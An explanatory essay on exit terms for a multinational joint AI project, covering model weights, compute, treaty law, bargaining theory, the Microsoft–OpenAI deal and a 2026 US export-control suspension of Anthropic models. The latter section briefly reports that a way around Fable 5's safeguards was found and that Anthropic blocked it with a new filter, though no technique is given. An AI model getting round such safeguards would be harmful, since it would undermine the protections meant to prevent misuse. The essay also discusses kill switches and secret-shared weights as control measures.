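# Exit rights in joint AI projects: what a state that leaves may take with it

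## What leaving a joint AI project would involve

A joint AI project is a body through which several governments fund, own and direct the building of advanced AI. No such body exists yet, though researchers have published designs for one. To join, a government would probably have to close its own AI programme, or promise never to start one, and send money and some of its best engineers to the project. Five years later it might want to leave, perhaps because it lost a vote on the goals that the project trains its AI to follow, or because an election brought in ministers who never liked the arrangement. The governments would then have to settle what the remaining members owe the one that leaves.

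A joint AI project's exit terms set out how a member leaves and what it takes with it, receives in payment or must hand over. A leaver might get a copy of the AI model, a share of the computing power, money, or nothing that would let it build AI alone. In a take-your-share exit, the leaver receives part of what the members built, in kind or in cash. The choice of terms matters long before anyone leaves, because a minister about to give up a national programme will want to know what the country would have left if the venture went badly, and the other members will want to know whether they are paying to equip a future rival.

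### What there is to take

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model, whether or not the people who paid for the training approve. A project can give a departing state a copy of the weights and keep its own. This makes the weights a copied share, meaning one that the leaver gains without reducing what anyone else holds. Sharing a copy still has drawbacks. It gives thieves a second place to try to steal the weights, and the leaver may become a competitor. If the model can do dangerous things, one more government can now do them, and this spread of a dangerous capability to more holders is called proliferation.

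A member may hold the model's weights well before it thinks of leaving. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a US-led project in which allied states jointly buy a world-leading cluster of chips and train a model on it, with security strong enough to resist another state's spies. Members could then use the model through an API, a remote connection that lets them send it requests while it stays on the cluster. Or the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member state, which would run the model itself. The choice between these arrangements settles much of the exit question in advance, because the project can cut off a departing member's API access, but a member that runs the model on its own machines already has the weights.

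Computing power, or compute, means the chips and the time on them. It works in the opposite way, because a chip that goes to the leaver is no longer available to the other members, which makes it a transferred share. The same proposal would have the project sell or transfer its chips to licensed bodies in the member states once training is over, so dividing the hardware is plausible. Location makes this harder, because the chips sit in data centres on some member's territory. If that member (the host state) leaves, it already has the chips, and the others have to work out how to get their property back.

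Engineers who go home take their know-how with them, including what they learned about preparing data and which training runs failed, and no clause can make them forget it. For a smaller state, this may be the hardest thing to replace with money. Spring Fu, who runs an academy at an AI university in Abu Dhabi, told the Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026) that a country can buy or build compute quickly, but that the investment sits idle without people able to use it. Training such people is her business, and she had in mind officials and corporate users as well as researchers, but her point also applies to a state that has let its own laboratories run down. A project can limit what its members learn only while they are members. One contributor to the online discussion of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* noted that Intelsat,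 the satellite body, shared all its technical information with its members, and suggested that an AI version could share less.

Money is the easiest of these things to divide, but the amount owed is probably the hardest to settle. Members might agree that a departing state should get back the value of its 2% share, then find that the model has no market price because it has never been on sale.

Model weights, chips or cash alone would be of little use to a state that leaves. To run the weights, it would need chips. To use the chips, it would need a model or the skill to train one. It could buy chips or a model with cash only if someone were willing to sell.

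### Outside options and hold-up

A member's outside option is what it would have if it left the project, or if the talks to found it failed. The term comes from bargaining theory. A good outside option helps a party get better terms, as when a house seller with a second buyer waiting gets a better price from the first. A state's outside option in AI might be its own programme, a place in another group, or the right to buy access from whoever has the best model.

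For most states, leaving to develop AI alone is not a strong option. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) states that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, though several acting together could keep some freedom of choice. Joining a project would weaken the option further, because the state's national programme would close, its staff would disperse, and its promise not to train rival models would take effect, while the project advanced beyond anything the state could rebuild alone.

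This exposes members to hold-up, in which others force worse terms on a member after it has made a commitment it cannot reverse. The textbook case is a supplier that builds a factory to serve a single customer, who then demands a lower price. Here the equivalent would be a state that shuts its laboratories in the first year and learns in the fourth that the majority wants to charge more for access, or to change the AI's goals in a way the state dislikes. It can complain, but the others know it has no working laboratories to return to. This can happen without anyone planning it, as long as the terms are open to renegotiation and one side would lose too much by leaving.

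A state that foresees hold-up by the other members may refuse to join, or may join and quietly keep a team at home. A guaranteed share on leaving would improve its outside option and so reduce the danger, by an amount that depends on how good the share is and how the members bargain. A member that hosts half the data centres, or makes a machine that nobody else can make, can also hold up the others, and a generous exit right would add to its already strong bargaining power.

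### A worked example: "Intelsat for AGI"

Designs for joint projects usually lack detail. The most useful exception is a plain-English treaty that the philosopher William MacAskill drafted in January 2026. It is an appendix to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, and more cheaply. The body the treaty would create is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built and owned a global satellite network. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar examined Intelsat's history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

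Under the draft, the project has nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to making advanced chips. The United States holds 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% goes to all countries "in good standing", which mainly means that they don't train frontier models without permission. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Members receive profits in proportion to what they invest.

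Votes are also allocated by equity, except that companies get none. Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. Major decisions need two-thirds. They include limits on the alignment target (the goals and rules that the project trains its AI to follow), the choice of laboratory to do the work, the release of weights, and amendments to the treaty. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other eight founders together would have 67%, just over the threshold. But if companies bought the whole 23%, those shares would carry no votes, so the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could take major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary of the proposal includes a condition that would prevent this, which is that two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, but the treaty text lacks it. This matters to a small founder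 because a lost vote on the alignment target is one of the likelier reasons for wanting to leave.

Half of the project's compute is in the United States and half is on the territory of other founders. The proposal adds two safeguards against an American takeover, though again the treaty text does not include them. The leaders of every founding state have access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, the project also encrypts the weights and gives each founder a part, so that unlocking them requires two-thirds of the founders to agree.

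A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, names Shamir's Secret Sharing as a method for the second safeguard. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the project would, roughly, hide the key to the weights as one number in the formula of a curve and give each founder one point on that curve. Any six points would determine the curve and so reveal the key, but five would leave every possible key as likely as before. A founder that left with its point therefore could not use it alone. But if four left together and refused to cooperate, the remaining five could not open the model either, unless the project had issued new points first.

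According to another footnote, the United States might not accept the kill switches, and a milder variant would give each founder ownership of a fixed fraction of the chips and the ability to destroy its own. A founder that left would then already own some of the chips, whereas under the main proposal it can stop the machines but has no evident claim to any of them. The argument on leaving would be about how to collect its chips from somebody else's data centre.

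Members also agree not to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a training run) unless the project approves and can check that the model will not be able to automate AI research to any serious degree. The project owns the models and all other intellectual property.

The draft has no article on withdrawing, expelling a member, winding up the project, or what happens to a departing member's equity. The closest provision is a sentence that makes the whole treaty an interim arrangement, with definitive arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

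The draft's articles on countries that never joined fill some of the gap. A leaver that kept below the training limit would presumably count as a non-member in good standing. It would get a small part of the profits, API access to buy for the models that the project chooses to open up, and a promise that nobody will use AI against its sovereignty. It would lose its vote and the right to buy frontier chips, which the draft lists as a benefit of membership. A leaver that restarted its own frontier programme would lose its good standing, and the draft cuts such countries out of all AI-related trade. The remaining members would decide whether a country is in good standing, which counts as a major decision. MacAskill wrote none of this with leavers in mind, but it would be severe as a set of exit terms.

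It would be unfair to rely too heavily on the draft, which MacAskill calls work in progress and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He has since become more hesitant about whether an international project is a good idea at all. The draft is useful because it gives numbers, so one can ask what a particular exit rule would give a country with 2% of the equity and a data centre on its soil.

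### What the law does with the silence

When a treaty has no rule on leaving, the default rule comes from general treaty law, set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The Convention, in force since 1980, governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. The United States has signed but never ratified the Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

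Under Article 54, a party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision for withdrawal. A party may not withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In either case, the party must give at least twelve months' notice.

It is debatable whether Article 56 would allow a state to withdraw under the MacAskill draft. Lawyers tend to find an implied right to leave in alliances and commercial treaties, but not in treaties that settle a border or end a war. A jointly owned enterprise with shareholders and profits, set up as an interim arrangement, looks like something a state can quit. But the members also promise to train no frontier models elsewhere, and the project is supposed to have a monopoly on AGI for a time. The remaining members would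 certainly argue that this promise would be worth little if any member could drop it on a year's notice, so the right to leave would be disputed just when a state tried to use it. Under Article 54, every party must consent to a departure, whereas an amendment adding a withdrawal article needs only two-thirds of the votes. The easiest legal way out may therefore be to amend the treaty first, which in practice means persuading Washington.

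Article 62 offers a narrower ground for leaving, a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how it would apply to treaties that cap AI development, and thinks the most likely case is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. The argument would be harder to make in a joint project, because governments that set up a body to build AGI can hardly claim later that they did not foresee its arrival or a race to build it.

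If a state does manage to withdraw, Article 70 governs what follows, unless the treaty or a separate agreement between the parties provides otherwise. The state is freed from its future duties under the treaty but keeps the rights and obligations that performance of the treaty has already created. A founder leaving the MacAskill project would gain a lot from this release, because the ban on training its own models would lapse. The rights it kept would be less useful than they sound. It would still be owed any profits already due, but it would have no claim to a copy of the weights, because the project has always owned the models. Its equity might survive as property or vanish along with its membership, and the text gives a court no guidance on which. By default, then, the leaver would regain its full freedom to build AI but receive nothing to build it with, and the remaining members could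 respond with a trade embargo.

Treaties in related fields seldom leave the terms of exit to chance. Finke looked at arms control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that their exit provisions deal mainly with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. For an AI treaty he recommends four months' notice, a third of the twelve-month default in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because builders have finished a frontier data centre in about that time and a signatory should not have to wait while an outsider catches up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would make a departing state give up its large chip clusters during a twelve-month notice period, rather than let it leave with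 its share.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed to protect the supply chains behind AI and to talk about its risks. The largest American-led grouping is Pax Silica, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips and equipment that AI depends on. Ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 (text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. Five of MacAskill's nine founders signed. A News reported that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow a week later.

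The Pax Silica declaration treats protecting sensitive technology as a shared task and proposes five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption, supply chains, security hubs, and the security of "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI. None of the five covers joint model training. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean records the complaint that the initiative is non-binding, though he still rates it the best-placed grouping of its kind. A state can leave a non-binding arrangement by no longer taking part.

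China's AI bloc, the World AI Cooperation Organization, has 29 initial founding members. Kazakhstan joined both it and the US-led Pax Silica within weeks. In Associated Press' *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026), the State Department warns that a trusted partner in Pax Silica cannot also take a substantial part in a competing vision. If that position becomes stricter, a state that left a joint project in one bloc might still be able to join the other, which would give it a better alternative to staying and alarm the partners it had left.

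Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the United States and China would meet to discuss risks and benefits and open a channel for serious incidents, but did not specify which incidents would count. According to the US Treasury Secretary, the only source for this, Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

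Most political demand for building AI jointly comes from elsewhere. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build the technology as well as govern it. In Europe, companies are moving first. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) describes a plan by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, and Mistral, a French AI developer, to build computing capacity for training models. ASML owns about 11% of Mistral, but a shareholder leaves a company by selling its shares, which give it no right to the model weights.

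None of these arrangements, as publicly described, gives several governments common ownership of a model. The closest parallels are research consortia. OpenGPT-X, which *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes, brought together ten German research centres, universities and companies. The Fraunhofer institute IAIS led the project, and a grant agreement fixed each partner's role. The partners were organisations within one country, and they were building an open model, whose weights outsiders can obtain. A partner that left such a consortium could still download the model, so its share in the weights would hardly come up. Governments that mean to keep their weights secret would have to write their own clause on a departing member's share.

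## The case for leaving with a working share

The most generous clause would let a departing member take a working share, meaning a copy of the weights, enough chips to run them, or both, so it could keep using advanced AI without anyone's permission. The argument for it starts from the danger of hold-up. If a state closed its laboratories and the project must give it something of comparable use when it leaves, joining is no longer irreversible, and its ministers have less reason to refuse.

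A working share would also protect a member that leaves over how the AI is trained. Suppose the member loses a vote on the alignment target and believes the project is now building an AI that nobody should build. A refund of its contribution would be little comfort, but a copy of the weights from before the change would let it keep running an AI trained on the rules it had agreed to.

Hardly anyone has argued that a state leaving a joint AI project should keep a working share. Designs for international AI bodies tend either to ignore departure, as MacAskill's draft treaty does, or to require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters. The case for it therefore has to draw on economists' work on bargaining, a theory about why people leave organisations or stay and complain, and one commercial partnership in which an investor held rights to the model weights. None of these sources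 concerns a treaty among governments, and some of them apply only loosely.

The closest match in theory is Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), which asks who should own the machines when two firms depend on each other and cannot write a contract that covers everything that might happen. The owner can take the machines away if the two fall out, so it can invest with less fear that the other firm will capture the return. An AI treaty would also leave a great deal open, because nobody drafting it would know what the finished model could do, and a right to take a share on leaving works much like ownership of part of the project. But when one firm owns the machines, the other has less reason to invest. If a small member's exit right makes the largest funder put in less money, the project may lose more than it gains.

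### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Each affects the other. For example, managers listen more carefully to a complaint from someone who could leave.

A small founder of a joint AI project would have little formal say under voting rules like those in MacAskill's draft. If it could leave with a working copy, a majority that wanted to change the alignment target would have to consider the risk that the founder would leave and become a second holder of the weights. The founder might then win a concession without leaving.

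Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways kept performing badly despite competition from trucks, and he suspected that the competition was part of the reason. The customers who cared most about good service, and who would have made trouble for the managers, had switched to trucks. Similarly, if the members of a joint AI project who are most worried about the alignment target are the first to leave with their copies, the project would still have its weights and most of its chips, but fewer members to object.

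An exit right also applies no matter why a member lost the vote. A state that wanted to remove a restriction on weapons work would leave with the same weights as a state that wanted to keep it. Whoever holds the weights can train the model further, so a copy keeps the old alignment target only as long as the departing state wants it to.

### An illustration: two states bargain over 100

The size and kind of the share both matter. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

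States A and B can build AI together or apart. Together they would produce benefits worth 100 units. Alone, A would make 40 and B would make 20. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed a solution for two parties who can both gain from a deal. When they can shift the benefits freely between them, each party gets what it would have without a deal, plus half of whatever is left. Here A and B would make a total of 60 alone, which leaves 40 to split. A gets 60 and B gets 40, so each gets 20 more than it would alone.

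Now suppose they join forces under a treaty with no exit terms. B closes its programme, and the partners build the data centres in A. Three years later, A asks to renegotiate the division of benefits. B has nothing to go back to, so its outside option is 0. A could carry on with the machines and staff on its own soil, so its outside option is 70. They split the remaining 30 equally, which gives A 85 and B 15. B would have had 20 if it had never joined. If B's government foresees this, it will stay out, and A will make 40 alone instead of the 60 it could have had.

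Suppose instead that the treaty entitles a departing B to chips worth 25, which A must give up. This transferred share raises B's outside option from 0 to 25 and lowers A's from 70 to 45. They still have 30 to split, so B now gets 25 plus 15, or 40. The exit right restores the original bargain without B having to use it.

A copy of the weights works less well. If the copy is worth *x* to B, it raises B's outside option by *x* and leaves A's at 70. The amount left to split shrinks to 30 − *x*, so B gets *x* + (30 − *x*)/2, or 15 + *x*/2. Each unit of copied value improves B's position by half a unit, while each unit of chips improved it by a whole one. The formula holds only up to *x* = 30, where B gets 30, still short of the original 40. Above that, the two outside options add up to more than 100, and the two states do better apart. A copy worth 40 would give B its 40, but only if B left.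 A would keep its 70, so in this arithmetic the break would harm neither state, though everyone who wanted a single project would lose out because there would be two rival projects.

This may be a weaker argument for chips over weights than it looks, because B may not need its full 40 back. The treaty only has to bring B up to 20 to make joining no worse than staying out, and a copy worth 10 or chips worth 5 would do that. A has a reason to offer one of them, because with the copy worth 10, B gets 20 and A gets 80, twice what A would make if B stayed away. The stronger state can therefore offer an exit right to get a partner, and the smallest right that works may be quite small.

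The example also assumes that B's copy does A no harm, which is unlikely if B competes with A by selling the same services or arming itself with the same model. Suppose a copy worth 20 to B also lowers A's outside option from 70 to 60. B then gets 30, against 25 if the copy had left A unharmed. Because the copy now harms A, it works partly like a transferred share, and it would have to be worth more than 40 to B, rather than 30, before the two would do better apart. A copy gives B more bargaining power the more its use would hurt the other members, which is a problem for anyone who prefers copies because they take nothing from those members.

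### When a threat to leave is empty

Splitting the surplus equally assumes that an outside option always affects the bargain, even if it is a poor one. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein, Avner Shaked, John Sutton and Asher Wolinsky, working in various combinations in the 1980s, showed that this depends on how the parties bargain. In their models the parties take turns making offers, and both lose from delay. Either can walk away, but a threat to leave for 20 isn't credible from someone who is getting 50 by staying. An outside option therefore matters only if it is better than what its holder would get from the bargain anyway. When it is, the other side has to match it but need not offer more. Economists call this the outside-option principle.

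Suppose A and B are equally patient and neither gets anything while they argue. At the start they split the 100 equally, because neither 40 nor 20 is better than 50. After B closes its programme, A's 70 is better than 50, so A takes 70 and B gets 30.

B has still lost 20 from its original share. But the 30 it is left with is more than the 20 it would have made alone, so it would have joined without any exit right. In this model, hold-up is unfair to B but doesn't deter it from joining, so one of the main arguments for a working share is much weaker.

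A copy of the weights does not help B inside the project. If the copy is worth less than 30, B would be worse off leaving with it, and A knows that. If it is worth more than 30, A cannot match it without accepting less than the 70 it could get outside, so the two part. Chips still help B, but now because of what A would lose by handing them over. A transfer of 20 cuts A's outside option to 50, so A can no longer demand more than half. How much use B could make of the chips hardly matters.

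| Situation | Outside options (A, B) | B gets, splitting the surplus | B gets, outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | 40, 20 | 40 | 50 |
| B has closed its programme, no exit right | 70, 0 | 15 | 30 |
| B may take chips worth 25 | 45, 25 | 40 | 50 |
| B may take a copy worth 20 | 70, 20 | 25 | 30 |
| The same copy also costs A 10 | 60, 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B may take a copy worth 40 | 70, 40 | B leaves with 40 | B leaves with 40 |

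The right model depends on what the parties fear. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two cases. In the first, something outside the parties' control, such as a spy scandal or the fall of a government, might end the talks and leave each side with its outside option. Every outside option then affects the deal, and the parties split the surplus. In the second, the only pressure to agree comes from delay, and leaving is always a choice, so the outside-option principle applies. The principle has some laboratory support. In an experiment that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton published in 1989, people bargaining over money behaved more as it predicts than as if they were splitting the surplus.

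A quarrel inside a joint AI project would often be slow, which seems to favour the second bargaining model. But the 70 and 30 split assumes that neither side gets anything during the quarrel, and a host state might still benefit. If A could keep running the data centres while B lost access, the result would move back towards 85 and 15. Similarly, a copy that B receives only on leaving gives it nothing during the quarrel, but if a licensed agency in B already runs the AI model on its own machines, B can keep using it during the talks, which strengthens its position under either bargaining model.

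In both models, B can also gain without receiving anything. If a lock on the weights or a kill switch cut A's outside option from 70 to 20, an equal split of the surplus would again give B 40. MacAskill's proposal relies on such devices. They protect a member that stays, but a member that had lost the argument about the alignment target and wanted to leave would still leave with nothing.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

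Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the closest thing in AI to a test of exit rights. Microsoft has never left, so the partnership can only show how useful the ability to leave was as a threat.

Microsoft wanted a working share for the same reason a small state would. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained why in May 2026 when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. GeekWire reported him as saying that investing in OpenAI was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", so he wanted access to the intellectual property that came out of the partnership, and he wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge. As a witness defending his company, Nadella had an interest in making its contracts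 look prudent. But the court also saw an email from April 2022 in which he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft had been a small supplier to IBM before outgrowing it in the personal computer business.

Microsoft's rights date from its first investment in OpenAI in 2019. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft gained access to most of OpenAI's technology, data and model weights, and would lose it if OpenAI achieved AGI. But OpenAI's announcement at the time, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), referred only to licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", so the exact scope of the early rights is uncertain.

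The later ones are clearer. By 2023 Microsoft had made three investments, totalling $13 billion. In return, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial, it had an exclusive licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to sell it too. Microsoft also had a right to OpenAI's know-how and could place 20 of its full-time employees inside the company. This arrangement secures know-how more thoroughly than a copy of the weights would, because the investor's own staff learn how the work is done before any dispute begins.

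Microsoft had much less formal power over decisions. It could take part in major decisions that affected how OpenAI sold its technology, but it had no seat on the board. Nadella said in court that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to the intellectual property but not control of the company (Redmondmag 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*).

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without giving Microsoft a say. Nadella (2023) assured customers in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" to carry out its plans. Within days he announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to run a new research team, and Microsoft offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. According to The American Bazaar, he told New York magazine that if OpenAI disappeared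 tomorrow, Microsoft would have "all the IP rights and all the capability". In a longer version of the quote in Windows Central, he adds that Microsoft has the people, compute and data to continue the work by itself.

The board took Altman back five days after dismissing him. Microsoft then had more influence over how OpenAI was run than its contract gave it. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) reports that Nadella had already promised changes in governance. GeekWire's account of the trial adds that he objected to two candidates for the new board because of their links to competitors, and suggested another who later joined it. He said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored his advice. Even so, this looks like an example of Hirschman's mechanism, since Microsoft had no vote but seems to have been heard because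 it could plausibly do without OpenAI.

It is harder to say how much of Microsoft's power came from its rights to the technology. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, written two days after the dismissal, attributed it mainly to cash. Microsoft had delivered only part of the money it had promised, and OpenAI trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres. Nadella could have cut off both the money and the computing, and done serious damage before OpenAI's lawyers reached a courtroom. Semafor attributed Microsoft's power to a combination of factors: it had the right to use the technology, knew how it worked, and was about to employ the people who had made it.

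The threat by hundreds of OpenAI employees to leave for Microsoft probably mattered most. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then to bring him back, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy the company. Microsoft's licence to last year's model made its job offer more credible, since employees who moved could expect to carry on with the same work, but the licence could not have caused that fear by itself.

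Microsoft owned the data centres, which makes it more like A than B. The episode suggests that a right to the weights strengthens a party that already has the chips and can hire the staff. It is little evidence that the same right would help a country with 2% of the equity and no large data centre, which could hardly offer to employ the whole project.

Another departure from OpenAI shows that a member can gain leverage, or at least do damage, even if it leaves without a share. Musk, one of the founders, wanted control under a new structure, and he left the board in early 2018 after the founders failed to agree on one. By Kahn's account, he withdrew a pledge of $1 billion, of which he says he had paid about $40 million. OpenAI then had to find money quickly, which led it to Microsoft. A large contributor can hurt a project by ceasing to pay, so exit rights would add to a power it already has.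 A small contributor gets no such power from leaving.

Microsoft's rights also had a serious gap, because they were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI, which is when Microsoft would have needed them most. The parties had to decide what counted as AGI. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, and that Willison cites, their 2023 agreement set the threshold at systems capable of earning the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. A government that accepted a similar clause would lose its exit right just as its partners gained their greatest advantage, and those partners might have the power to declare when that happened.

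The two companies have since rewritten the terms twice. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to the confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or 2030 ended, whichever came first. The restructuring that year also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave it rights to technology developed after AGI, which Piedmont Exedra notes it had not had before. Under the April 2026 terms, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may offer its products through any cloud company. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 whatever its technology achieves, up to a fixed total.

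Fixed dates have thus replaced a threshold that nobody could define well, and a treaty could easily use fixed dates too. Each company has also become less dependent on the other, yet they are still partners. That is evidence against the fear that a partner holding a working share will soon leave, but only mild evidence, because Microsoft had a very profitable reason to stay. A January 2023 memo to its board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment.

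### The access cut-off of June 2026

States that rely on someone else's AI learned in June 2026 how quickly they could lose it. On 9 June, Anthropic, an American developer, had released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

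At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an American law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

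On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirms the dates and reports that the controls were lifted 18 days after the withdrawal.

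Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article, reports that the European Commission was still negotiating to get the model in early July and that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit.

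The direct damage was probably small, since the models had been out for three days and customers could fall back on older ones. Foreign governments had more reason to worry about how the decision was made. Anthropic disagreed with the order and said so publicly, but complied the same day, so its goodwill did not protect customers. A second American supplier was not a safe alternative either. That same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the US government's request.

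In Britain, Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether dependence on American companies had become a weakness in national security. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that Britain should build up "technologies that no one else can do without" (Computer Weekly, *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*). In terms of the example, she wanted to lower A's outside option, by making Britain harder to do without, more than to raise Britain's own. The European Commission published an action plan on 7 July. According to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026), the Commission concedes in the plan that developers outside the EU build most frontier AI, and that access to it often depends on opaque processes.

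The first collective response was to ask for better access. At the G7 summit on 17 June, leaders proposed a "trusted partnership" for sharing frontier models (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*). At a lunch during the summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, but the lunch produced no binding commitments (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

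A member of a joint project would have stronger claims than these governments and companies, which were customers. But a treaty right to use a model on machines in the United States would still depend on an American government choosing to respect it. A member with the weights and enough chips at home could have kept working throughout June. That is the best practical argument for a working share. It is also a reason to give members their share before any dispute, since the same export controls could later stop the weights from leaving the country.

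The reason for the order, however, counts against letting a departing state take a working share. The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the method exposed nothing dangerous and that weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and installed it before Fable 5 came back. It could apply the filter to every user because it controlled all access to the model. A government running its own copy would have had to install the filter itself, and could have decided not to.

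## The case for paying leavers in money

A departing member could take its share in cash instead. The remaining members would keep all the chips and the only copy of the weights, which avoids the risks of theft and misuse that come with a second copy. The leaver's motives would also matter less, because cash would not give it immediate use of the model.

Cash is also a transferred share, so in the bargaining example of states A and B, a right to 25 in cash would help B as much as the right to chips worth 25. Cash is easier to handle than chips because the members can set any sum, spread it over several years, and pay it to a state that has no data centre for chips.

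Governments have already run a joint technology business on roughly these terms.

### How Intelsat paid its leavers

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's draft treaty, in 1964. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created two years earlier, managed its satellite network. According to *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, the US government wanted a quick victory in the space race and wanted its satellites to reach developing countries first. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and by 1969 its network covered every continent. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

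Intelsat's first exit terms were harsh. They appear in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British printing of the 1964 treaty. The members owned the satellites and control equipment jointly, in proportion to what each had paid towards a programme estimated to cost $200 million. Any member could leave on three months' notice, but it had to pay what it already owed, plus a sum for the future cost of contracts signed before it gave notice. If the leaver and the governing committee could not agree on that sum within three months, the committee decided it alone.

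When a member left, its share passed to the remaining members, and the article on withdrawal gave the leaver nothing in return. A member that wanted value for its share had to find another state to take over its rights and obligations, and the committee had to approve the transfer. But the treaty was temporary, and it required its replacement to safeguard the members' investment.

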